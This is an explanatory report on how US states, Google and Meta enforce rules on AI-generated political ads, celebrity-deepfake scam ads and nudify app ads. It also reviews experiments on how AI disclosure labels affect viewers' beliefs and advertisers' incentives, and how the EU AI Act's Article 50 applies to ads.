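By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed some law on AI-generated media that applies to political ads, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). These laws most commonly require a disclaimer. Greenwood counts 30 states with such a requirement, so at least four of the 34 states where Wesleyan found AI-made ads did not require one. A missing disclaimer therefore doesn't prove that an ad broke state law or a platform's rule.

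States seem to have enforced these laws little so far. Gueorguieva and colleagues write that a lack of litigation leaves it unclear which uses of AI the laws cover, and that election boards often lack the technical capacity to monitor new technology. The Express Tribune (2026) described the state laws as largely untested. In *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in September that campaigns were still failing to disclose AI despite the laws.

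A platform sees an ad before voters do, can question the advertiser directly, and can refuse the ad without proving anything to a court. A state election board usually has to wait until the ad has run and somebody has complained. Most of the laws also apply only for a set period before an election, ranging from 30 to 120 days, while the platforms' rules apply all year.

State law reaches further in other respects. It can cover the same ad on television, on streaming services and on X, which doesn't require advertisers to declare AI. It can also impose legal penalties, whereas a campaign that Meta catches may lose only the time it takes to declare the AI and resubmit the ad. States can also require records. Washington requires campaigns to report the vendors, costs and target audiences of ads that use synthetic media, and Colorado requires AI-made deepfakes to carry metadata identifying the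 tool and the time of creation. Either kind of record would help find undeclared ads if campaigns kept it honestly.

Bruce Blakeman's ads in the New York governor's race could be treated differently under state law and the platforms' rules. Gueorguieva and colleagues classify New York's election law on AI as one about deception. Such a law would be hard to apply to the Tooth Fairy ad, since no voter would think she was real. The case is stronger against the ad with invented scenes of Kathy Hochul. The on-screen statement that the campaign had asked AI for that ad might help Blakeman with a state regulator, but not with the platforms.

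Strict enforcement by a platform or a state would fall mostly on Republicans. In the October figures, Republican advertisers accounted for 81% of the AI-made ads and Democrats for 12%. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favorably to such ads, which gives Republican campaigns less reason to hold back. If both parties left out declarations equally often, a platform that rejected undeclared deepfakes regardless of party would reject about seven Republican ads for each Democratic one. That may give companies that conservatives have long accused of bias a reason to label ads quietly rather than reject them.

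## Enforcement against deepfake scams and ads for abusive AI apps

Google and Meta both ban ads that use a famous person's likeness to defraud viewers, even if the advertiser declares the deepfake. Both also act against ads for "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. These bans apply to commercial ads, for which the companies rarely require a declaration, and advertisers who break them risk losing their accounts.

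### What the bans cover

Google's *Unacceptable business practices* prohibits advertisers from scamming people out of money or personal information by impersonating a public figure or falsely claiming a connection to one. Public figures include officials, entertainers, athletes, online influencers and well-known company founders. One of Google's examples is an AI-generated video that makes a popular YouTuber seem to endorse a get-rich-quick scheme. Google began enforcing the rule in March 2024, and a month later in France, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Prohibit Using Famous People Or Brands*.

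Meta's *Unacceptable Business Practices* policy forbids ads that use "the image of a famous person and misleading tactics" to bait people into engaging, a practice the company calls "celeb bait".

Neither rule depends on whether AI made the ad. Genuine footage of a singer with a false caption about an investment fund breaks both. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to decide whether a video is synthetic, which is the hardest part of catching an undeclared political deepfake. The reviewer still needs to know whether the famous person agreed to appear. Google leaves it to the advertiser to prove consent, and suggests that anyone appealing a suspension send contracts or a public statement from the person.

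The rules also apply to politicians' images, but only in scam ads. A super PAC can run a deepfake of Senator Ossoff in a beauty salon if it declares the deepfake, but no advertiser can run one of him recommending a fraudulent crypto fund, even with a declaration.

Because both rules concern famous people, a scammer can avoid them by inventing a doctor. Other rules then apply, such as Meta's ban on exaggerated health claims that mislead people into buying. But a reviewer has to judge the product instead of recognizing a face, which is often harder.

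Google's *Sexually explicit content* policy prohibits ads for sites or apps that claim to generate deepfake pornography, for instructions on making it, and for comparisons of such services. The rule covers what an ad promotes, so an ad can break it without containing an AI-generated image. It applies whether or not the person shown in the synthetic content consented. Google began enforcing the rule on May 30, 2024, according to its *Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)* (2024).

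Google classes violations of both its rules as egregious, so it suspends the account on detection, without warning and normally for good. By contrast, an election advertiser that leaves out a declaration gets at least seven days' notice before suspension. Google may be more lenient about sexual content in practice, because the same policy page advises advertisers to fix or remove a rejected ad to avoid suspension for repeated violations.

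### How Meta matches faces

In October 2024 Meta began testing facial recognition against celeb bait. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes the process:

1. Meta's ad review suspects that an ad is a scam and that it shows a public figure whom scammers are likely to imitate.
2. Software compares the face in the ad with that person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures.
3. If the faces match and Meta determines that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad.
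4. Meta deletes the face data it took from the ad, whether or not it found a match.

A face match identifies the person in an ad but doesn't show that the ad is a scam, since celebrities also appear in honest ads. It works equally well on deepfakes and stolen photographs. It is most useful when Meta already has doubts about an ad. For example, an unknown company offering high returns on crypto looks much more suspicious if the man in its video is identified as a famous broadcaster.

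Meta compares faces only in ads that its software already suspects, so a scam that looks like an ordinary ad never gets a face check. Face matching also can't recognize a cloned voice over stock footage. In some cases a person examines the images instead, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams*.

AAP's *Meta uses facial recognition to spot scam celebrity ads* reports that Meta extended its facial recognition system to the UK and the EU only after working with regulators. At one point, Social Media Today described the system as running in three markets, with Instagram still to come. By February 2026, the program had grown to protect the images of more than 500,000 celebrities and public figures worldwide, according to Meta (2026). Meta was also using face matching during the US election season.

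Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that user reports of celebrity scam ads had fallen by 22% since the system was introduced, and that facial recognition more than doubled the number of these ads Meta detected and removed in testing.

Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of how many celebrity scam ads Meta was missing. If the old system caught 18 of every 100, users would see the other 82. If the new system caught 36, users would see 64, which is 22% fewer. Doubling detection produces a drop this small only if detection was poor to begin with, and on these numbers the improved system would still miss nearly two thirds of the ads. The estimate assumes that reports fall in proportion to the ads people see, that scammers didn't change how many ads they submitted, and that the test results held in normal use. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

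### Google's suspension of impersonation accounts

Google responded to AI-generated ads impersonating public figures mainly by suspending advertisers' accounts. Rodriguez (2025), in *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI*, writes that Google assembled more than 100 experts, who changed its misrepresentation policy so that it could suspend the advertisers behind these ads. Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts, and reports of these ads fell by 90% in 2024.

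Closing an account makes sense when its owner would otherwise upload a new version of the same video. But one scammer can open hundreds of accounts, so 700,000 accounts may belong to far fewer people.

Google's 90% fall is far larger than Meta's 22%, but Google doesn't publish the number of reports before or after. The fall may also be measured from a peak, since Google acted when these ads were surging. Some scammers probably moved to other platforms or began impersonating less famous people. Google's report for 2025 gives no separate figure for impersonation ads, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement lasted.

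### What the companies' totals measure

The totals below come from Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2024 and from Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*.

| Google's enforcement | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads blocked or removed | 5.1 billion | 8.3 billion | +63% |
| Scam-related ads blocked or removed | 415 million | 602 million | +45% |
| Accounts suspended | 39.2 million | 24.9 million | −36% |
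| Accounts suspended for scams | 5 million | 4 million | −20% |

Google removed more scam ads in 2025 but closed fewer scam accounts. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google attributes the overall fall in suspensions to more accurate enforcement. That may be right, especially as suspensions had tripled in 2024 from 12.7 million in 2023. The rise in scam ad removals is harder to interpret, because scammers may have submitted more ads or Google may have caught a larger share of them. AI tools also make it easy to produce many versions of one ad, which would raise the count even if the number of scams stayed the same.

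In the 2025 report, Google's figure of more than 99% of violating ads stopped before they ran is a share of the 8.3 billion ads it blocked or removed. The rest could be as many as 83 million ads that people might have seen.

Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This is a weaker claim than Google's, which covers ads stopped before anyone saw them. An ad could run on Facebook for a week and still count toward Meta's 92% if Meta found it before a user complained. Meta also continues to close accounts, and AFP's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reported one such operation in September 2026.

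The number of removals doesn't show what share of scam ads a platform missed. If scammers placed 170 million ads on Meta in 2025, removing 159 million would have left about 6% of them. If they placed 1.6 billion, the same removals would have left about 90%. More removals next year could mean better detection or more scam ads.

Meta already publishes a more useful measure, prevalence, for other kinds of content. Prevalence is the share of views that go to violating material, which Meta estimates by checking a sample. For adult nudity on Facebook, prevalence was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. A similar estimate for scam ads would include ads that Meta's systems missed, at least those that reviewers could recognize in the sample. Meta has promised more comprehensive data on scams in future reports.

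Without prevalence figures, the companies rely on falling user reports. According to Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025), reports of scam ads fell by more than 50% over 15 months. Reports reflect what people see more closely than removals do, but they also depend on how easy reporting is and whether users think it worthwhile. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists inadequate reporting tools among Meta's failings, along with millions of scam ads that produced billions of views in the EU. Meta rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

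### What Reuters found in Meta's documents

A Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz, published on November 6, 2025 and included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, drew on internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. That figure covers more than fraud because it includes ads for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Another document estimated annual revenue of about $7 billion from "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud.

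Staff also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion of these higher-risk ads a day. This figure isn't directly comparable with Meta's public total, because it counts views and the total counts separate ads. At an average of 10,000 views per ad, the roughly 5.5 trillion views a year would come from about 550 million different ads, more than three times as many as Meta removed in 2025. At 100,000 views per ad, they would come from about 55 million.

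Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. It let likely scammers below that threshold keep advertising at a higher price. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Some impersonation also fell outside the rules. In April 2025 Meta staff found $250,000 of scam crypto ads from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that "current policies would not flag this account". Meta told Reuters it removed the ads for other reasons. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff judged that 23% broke the company's policies and that the rest violated their spirit but not their letter.

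One document also weakens the evidence from user reports. In 2023, staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. These reports concerned messages rather than ads, but people who get no response when they report messages may also stop reporting ads.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" that distorted the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that it counted many legitimate ads and that Meta had later found the true number to be lower. Meta declined to provide that number. The objection is plausible for a broad projection covering many kinds of banned goods, but it is less convincing for the 95% threshold and the higher prices, which were Meta's choices about how to treat advertisers it suspected.

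The documents also show that Meta aimed to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. The share was 10.1% in 2024, and the targets were 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The 2027 target was still more than half the 2024 share.

### Why a platform might tolerate scam ads

A platform earns money from a scam ad just as it does from any other ad, while the victim bears most of the loss. The victim doesn't pay the platform and usually has no contract with it over the ad.

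A high threshold for banning advertisers legitimately protects honest businesses. Suppose Meta's systems accurately rate 100 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent. Banning them all would stop 80 scammers but also cut off 20 honest businesses. A company that cared only about fairness to advertisers might ban only those rated at least 95% likely to be fraudulent. But that threshold would also preserve the revenue from all 100, so fairness to advertisers and profit both favor it, and only the interests of the people being defrauded count against it.

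Charging suspected scammers higher prices, which Meta's staff called "penalty bids", is a compromise between banning them and doing nothing. Suppose a scammer buys 100,000 views a day at $10 per thousand, for $1,000. If Meta raises the price to $15 and the scammer cuts back to 60,000 views, for $900, users see 40% fewer of the scammer's ads and Meta loses $100 a day. A ban would remove all the ads but cost Meta $1,000 a day. In both cases, Meta could recover some of the loss by selling the space to other advertisers.

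Real results were apparently similar. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. The policy reduced harm compared with leaving the price unchanged, but it works best against scammers with thin profit margins. A fraud that takes thousands of dollars from each victim can probably absorb the extra cost. The policy also penalizes honest advertisers that the software wrongly suspects.

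According to the documents, the team vetting questionable advertisers in the first half of 2025 couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the limit would have let the team remove less than 4% of that revenue. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's target partly supports this, because cutting the share of revenue from violating ads by 2.8 percentage points in a year would cost far more than 0.15%, unless other teams made most of the cuts.

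Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, but according to one document, revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document said Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

Taiwanese regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Meta's tests found that verification reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. But its systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, so Meta recovered much of the revenue and the harm shifted to those countries.

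Meta's experience with advertisers from China suggests that the company can do more against scam ads when it chooses to. About 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads in 2024. A dedicated team reduced this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then paused the team's work and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked for greater efforts against scams worldwide. Still, scammers' ingenuity alone is unlikely to explain the rebound, since Meta had stopped using a method that had recently worked.

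Meta also has incentives to act against scams, which drive away users and legitimate advertisers, as the company itself argues. In a 2022 document, it directed staff to concentrate on impersonation of celebrities and major brands because this risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. That may partly explain why Meta built face matching for famous people first, since they can embarrass the company in a way that most scam victims can't.

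Meta's AI tools can also make scam ads more persuasive. As a test, Horwitz bought ads offering a 10% weekly investment return through agencies that resell access to Meta's ad accounts. Meta's Advantage+ software suggested ten new versions, including ones with AI-generated people and the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined them. Meta approved the original ads within about 20 minutes, and more than 20,000 people saw them. Meta's policy at the time would have put an AI label on versions with photorealistic people, but viewers could not have learned from it that the returns were impossible.

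Outsiders who search Meta's Ad Library can underestimate the problem too. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam ads they found. By the end they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none on the last four days. Stone replied that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. That is true of the ads Meta deleted, but once staff have removed scam ads from a search's results, those results no longer fairly represent the other ads on the platform.

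### Suing the advertisers

In February 2026 Meta also sued advertisers in Brazil and China over celeb bait, including a Brazilian operation that allegedly used deepfakes of a prominent doctor to sell unapproved health products and then sold courses teaching the same methods. It sued a Vietnamese advertiser over cloaking, the practice of showing harmless web content to the ad review system and something else to real visitors.

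Meta also sent legal warnings to eight former business partners, some of which had rented out trusted accounts to help clients evade enforcement. Two months earlier, Reuters had found a market in such accounts, where setting one up cost $30 or less. Lawsuits can deter companies with assets and a known address, but suing takes longer and costs more than opening another account.

### Ads for "nudify" apps

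The best-documented case is CrushAI, an app that let users generate nude images of real people without their consent. 404 Media's *Meta sues nudify app that keeps advertising on Instagram* reports that the app's maker repeatedly violated Meta's policies, buying thousands of ads on Instagram and Facebook. Thousands appeared in early January 2025 alone, according to Quartz's *Meta sues AI-powered 'nudify' app*, and Senator Dick Durbin wrote to Zuckerberg about them in February.

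In June 2025 Meta sued the app's maker, Joy Timeline HK Limited, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Joy Timeline had repeatedly tried to get around ad review after Meta removed its ads. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Meta also promised to share information about nudify ads and accounts with other technology companies. This could help because the apps advertise in many places and some are available in the app stores.

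Within a week of the announcement, Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked more companies to the CrushAI apps. The Apple and Google store listings for one of the apps, Crushmate, described it as a chat product offering emotional support, while its social media ads offered to make nude images of real women. A reviewer who checked only the store listing would have seen an ordinary AI companion, so enforcing the ban requires comparing the ad, the listing and what the app does.

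The counts of CrushAI ads include only those that journalists found, so the real number was probably higher. The counts also predate the lawsuit, so they can't show whether it reduced the ads.

Meta's published totals can't show whether nudify ads are becoming more or less common. Even 10,000 nudify ads would equal less than 0.01% of the scam ads Meta removed in 2025, so they could double or disappear without visibly changing the total. Google's 2025 report has the same limitation, because its figures for sexual content don't separate ads for deepfake tools from other sexual ads. More useful figures would be how many nudify ads ran, how many people saw them and how long Meta or Google took to remove them.

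## What AI labels do to viewers and advertisers

Google and Meta remove the scam ads and nudify app ads they catch, but they leave declared political deepfakes up, so the declaration rule can protect viewers only through the label. Viewers may overlook the label, or notice it and believe the ad anyway. The label may also lower their opinion of the advertiser, and advertisers who expect that may not declare their use of AI.

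### Whether viewers notice

MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested four ways of labeling AI-made video ads on 900 Americans. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* gives the share of viewers in each group who recognized that AI had made the ad:

| Label | Share who recognized AI |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Icon throughout the ad | 38% |
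| Text in seconds four to six | 40% |
| Text in the first three seconds | 46% |
| Text throughout the ad | 49% |

If the five groups were equal in size, each had 180 people, so the icon's two-point gain could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gain from continuous text is probably real, but half the viewers in that group still didn't recognize the ad as AI-made.

A label behind a menu reaches only people who open the menu. The closest evidence on how often people do so concerns AdChoices, the small icon on many online ads that leads to information about ad targeting. In the Digital Advertising Alliance's *DAA AdChoices Consumer Awareness and Attitudes Survey 2026* (2026), 67% of about 1,000 American adults said they had ever clicked the icon, including 23% who said they did so regularly. These figures may be too high, because the alliance runs the AdChoices program and people tend to overstate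 such habits. They also don't show what share of ads people check. For example, someone who sees 50 ads a day and opens one menu a month checks about one ad in 1,500.

Studies of behavior are less encouraging than the survey. *Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur et al., 2018) summarizes earlier tests in which phone users couldn't find and click the AdChoices icon on a small screen. Other users thought the icon would tell them more about the product. BriefGlance's *AdChoices Icon Hits Record Recognition, But Does It Equal Real Control?* cites a 2010 study in which users who had opted out of tracking through the system accounted for only 0.23% of ad views. Opting out takes more effort than opening the menu, so that figure probably understates how many people open it.

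People also have little reason to open the menu unless they already suspect something. A viewer who believes that a governor really confessed to bribery won't go looking for a notice that AI made the video. Menu labels are more useful to reporters and researchers, who check ads deliberately.

### Whether a label changes belief

In most experiments, a visible label makes people somewhat less likely to believe that a pictured event happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments on misleading AI-made images with 7,579 Americans. Every label tested reduced belief. "AI-generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and "Manipulated" by 0.27.

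All the images in those experiments were AI-made and misleading, so the results can't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether they do with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts. Half had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. Some participants saw labels on the AI-made images and others saw none.

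When a false claim came with an AI-made image, people correctly rejected it 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at separating true claims from false. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true.

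AI labels on political ads could help a campaign that deceives without AI. An ad that pairs genuine footage with a false accusation carries no AI label, so it may look more trustworthy next to a labeled ad.

Labels could also help undeclared deepfakes by making unlabeled images more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made images. Two of the three groups saw labels on half of the AI-made images. The labels lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by about 9 points on a 100-point scale (0.27 standard deviations). Seeing labels raised belief in unlabeled images by about 2 points (0.057 standard deviations). Most of that increase seems to have come from genuine photographs. For unlabeled fakes alone, the increase was about 1 point and could have been chance.

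These figures suggest that partial labeling does more good than harm on average. If a label lowers belief in each fake that carries it by 9 points and raises belief in each unlabeled fake by 2 points, average belief in fakes falls as long as more than about 18% of them are labeled. In Wesleyan's October count, about 27% of the AI-made political ads had a disclaimer. But this average counts all fakes equally, and the advertisers who leave out the label may be the ones running the most harmful fakes.

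Two other studies differ on how large this side effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images in which the total effect was close to zero, because labels made later unlabeled fakes seem more authentic but also made people more skeptical in general.

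A platform may not be able to prevent the side effect by explaining that some AI-made ads have no label. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), a similar effect with warnings on disputed content persisted even after researchers explained the labeling policy to participants.

A label can also change who or what people think made an ad without changing how much the ad influences them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a written message about a public policy and attributed it to an AI expert, a human expert or no one. PsyPost reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 points with or without the label. A fabricated video differs from a written argument because it is presented as evidence, but many deepfake attack ads also contain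 an argument. Viewers who learn that AI made the scenes of Senator Ossoff's beauty treatments may still remember that his campaign paid a makeup artist.

### What a label costs the advertiser

Scott Babwah Brennen's team at New York University tested how AI disclaimers affect the candidates who use them, an experiment he described in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About 1,000 participants, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*, saw two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. The ads carried the disclaimer required by Michigan, the one required by Florida, or none. They seemed to come from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate with no clear party.

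The disclaimers lowered participants' ratings of the candidates who used AI. Brennen called the effects "pretty small" and thought this was partly because many viewers hadn't noticed the disclaimer. Ratings fell for candidates of the participant's own party and for nonpartisan candidates, but not for the other party's candidates, probably because participants already rated those candidates low. Campaigns use ads partly to raise money and turn out their own supporters, so even a small loss among them matters.

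The team didn't expect the results for attack ads. Without a disclaimer, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally. With one, the attacker's rating fell significantly but the target's didn't change, so the label didn't measurably repair the damage to the person attacked.

The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found a similar penalty when it tested two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one made without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Some viewers of each version saw a disclaimer saying that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval of the message fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Trust fell measurably when the disclaimer was in large type, but many viewers missed it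 in small type.

Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are harmful. The word "manipulated" also suggests wrongdoing in a way that Google's "This audio was computer generated" doesn't, so the platforms' own labels may hurt campaigns less. But the result for the ad made without AI suggests that viewers penalize the notice itself. A campaign that uses AI harmlessly could be hurt as much by disclosing it as one that fabricates a speech.

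In commercial advertising, the largest reported loss from AI labels comes from a field test on Google's display ad network by researchers at New York University and Emory University. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads made entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but that disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that this drop is relative to unlabeled ads made by people.

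An advertiser that has already made its ad with AI would lose more than 31.5% of its clicks by labeling it. Dataïads, a vendor of AI advertising tools, gives the click rates as 3.73% for the human ads and 4.44% for the AI ads. In 10,000 views, the human ad would get 373 clicks, the unlabeled AI ad 444, and the labeled AI ad about 256, so adding the label would lose the advertiser about 42% of its clicks. An advertiser that intended to label its ad would get more clicks from a human-made one, so a strictly enforced label might lead honest advertisers to give up AI.

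MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight studies by Patil and Rice, some using data from Meta, in which disclosing AI use reduced click rates by 2.23 percentage points. People took the label as a sign of low effort and a poor product. The negative effect was larger for handmade goods and smaller for brands that emphasized machine efficiency. *AI in disguise*, which analyzes more than 16 billion ad views, finds that ads with AI-made images outperform those with human-made images only when they don't look AI-made. A visible label would presumably remove that advantage.

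MediaScience found no such loss. In its test, 54% of viewers remembered the brand unprompted when the ad had no label, compared with 61% when a text label stayed on screen throughout. However, people can remember a brand and still be less inclined to click on its ad. Marketing Dive reports that MediaScience ran the study with MediaPet, its own AI video platform, which benefits if advertisers think labels are harmless.

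### Whether it pays to declare

An advertiser deciding whether to declare has to compare two costs. Let C be the votes or sales it would lose because of the label, valued in dollars. Let p be the chance that the platform catches an undeclared ad, and F the loss if it does. If the advertiser cares only about money, staying silent is cheaper when

p × F < C

The figures below are invented. In this example, a campaign has spent $200,000 on an ad and the platform catches one in ten undeclared ads.

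| Situation | Cost of declaring (C) | Loss if caught (F) | Expected cost of silence (p × F) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label; platform rejects the ad | $10,000 | $30,000 | $3,000 | Silence |
| Visible label; platform suspends the account | $10,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | Declaring |
| Label in a menu; platform rejects the ad | $100 | $30,000 | $3,000 | Declaring |
| Deepfake that works only if viewers believe it; platform suspends the account | $150,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | Silence |

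In the first row, declaring is cheaper for the campaign only if the chance of being caught is at least one in three. Suspension lowers that threshold to one in 50. But platforms can't safely suspend every account they suspect, because most flags for undeclared political deepfakes are likely to be wrong. Google also gives seven days' warning before a suspension, so the second row hardly applies in the last week of a campaign.

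The third row shows a tradeoff in where platforms put labels. A label in a menu does the advertiser almost no harm, so even weak enforcement makes declaring worthwhile, but few viewers will see it. A label on the ad informs more viewers but gives advertisers more reason to avoid being labeled. A platform that moves labels into menus could therefore get more declarations while informing fewer viewers.

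The last row is the most worrying, because advertisers lose the most by declaring the ads that most need a label. An advertiser loses little by declaring an AI-generated sunset, but a fabricated confession is nearly worthless once viewers know it is fake. Self-declaration therefore tends to label the harmless ads and miss the deceptive ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) makes the general point from signaling theory that a self-declared label is reliable only if someone enforces it.

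Google and Meta rarely require a declaration for commercial ads, so where no law requires one either, F is close to zero and leaving an ad unlabeled is cheaper whenever the label costs anything. At the click rates from the field test, an advertiser that earns $1 per click would lose about $19,000 per million views by labeling its ad. This incentive is consistent with Resemble AI's finding that almost no ads mention AI in their text, although the advertisers may never have considered the question.

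The inequality leaves out any benefit from disclosing AI use. Le et al. (2026) found that when consumers felt an ad explained AI's role clearly, they considered the way it was made more credible and liked the ad more. In a small interview study that MediaCat describes, 18- to 30-year-olds trusted ads "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated" ones. If B is the value of that trust, silence is cheaper only when p × F < C − B, so a large enough B would make declaring worthwhile without any enforcement.

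These two studies are better evidence about how to disclose AI use than about whether to, since an advertiser that discloses nothing doesn't have to choose how. The evidence that disclosure lowers trust is also broader. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so an advertiser can't avoid the loss by explaining that the platform required the label.

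Some advertisers will disclose AI use anyway because they think it is right. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, only 20% of Republican political consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones said it would be ethical to make a whole campaign ad with AI without disclosing it. Those views probably explain some of the disclaimers that appear on ads. But a consultant who thinks it is wrong to leave out the disclosure may still recommend doing so when an opponent's unlabeled ads are working.

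The penalty could also shrink as AI becomes ordinary. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people distrusted Airbnb profiles labeled as AI-written only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. If viewers come to assume that every ad involves AI, a label may do the advertiser little harm. Viewers would also learn little from it, unless it distinguished a retouched background from an invented speech.

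## How the rules for one ad change from country to country

Advertisers who expect a label to lose them clicks or votes have reason to declare AI only when required, which depends on where the ad runs. Two ads illustrate the differences. In the mattress company's ad, a synthetic performer wakes up rested. In a campaign video, a rival candidate appears to admit taking bribes, which never happened. In both examples, the advertiser used an outside AI tool and is willing to follow the rules.

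### The mattress ad in the EU

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" to disclose that AI made or altered it. Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026), the term covers realistic people, objects, places and events that don't exist but plausibly could, as well as real ones, if the content would falsely appear authentic. One of the guidelines' examples is a realistic AI-made influencer trying out a sponsored product, so the woman on the mattress almost certainly needs a label.

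The Commission would let a company show a real car against an AI-generated background without a label, provided the ad doesn't mislead people about the car. If AI makes the product itself look better than it is, however, the image can count as a deep fake. A real mattress in an AI-generated bedroom may therefore not need a label, but a mattress that AI has made to look thicker probably does.

The duty falls on the "deployer", the person or organization that uses the AI system. In *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission explains that a company remains the deployer when freelancers operate the AI on its behalf and under its control. An independent agency is more likely to be the deployer, which fits the Austrian trade guide's statement that agencies usually carry the duty. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of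 worldwide turnover.

Google and Meta don't take on this duty by carrying someone else's ad, but regulators can press them separately under the DSA, the EU's law on large platforms. The DSA lists prominent marking of realistic fakes, whatever tool made them, among the measures that very large platforms may use to reduce risks to society.

The label has to be clear the first time a person sees the ad. The Commission rules out information "hidden under layers of menu options" and anything else people can easily miss. A notice at the start of a video isn't enough if viewers may join partway through.

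The Commission lets advertisers rely on a platform's labeling tool if the resulting label is clear. Google's tool should qualify because it puts the notice on the ad itself. Meta's default label is in a menu, so an advertiser who relied on it would probably break the law.

Meta does have a way to show a more visible label. Jon Loomer's *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More* describes an easily overlooked checkbox that Meta was offering some advertisers in June 2026. Ticking it puts the label next to "Sponsored" where local law requires disclosure, and Loomer listed California, New York, India and Taiwan. The EU's disclosure duty had not yet begun, and Meta may have added the EU since. If it hasn't, the mattress company has to put its own notice in the picture.

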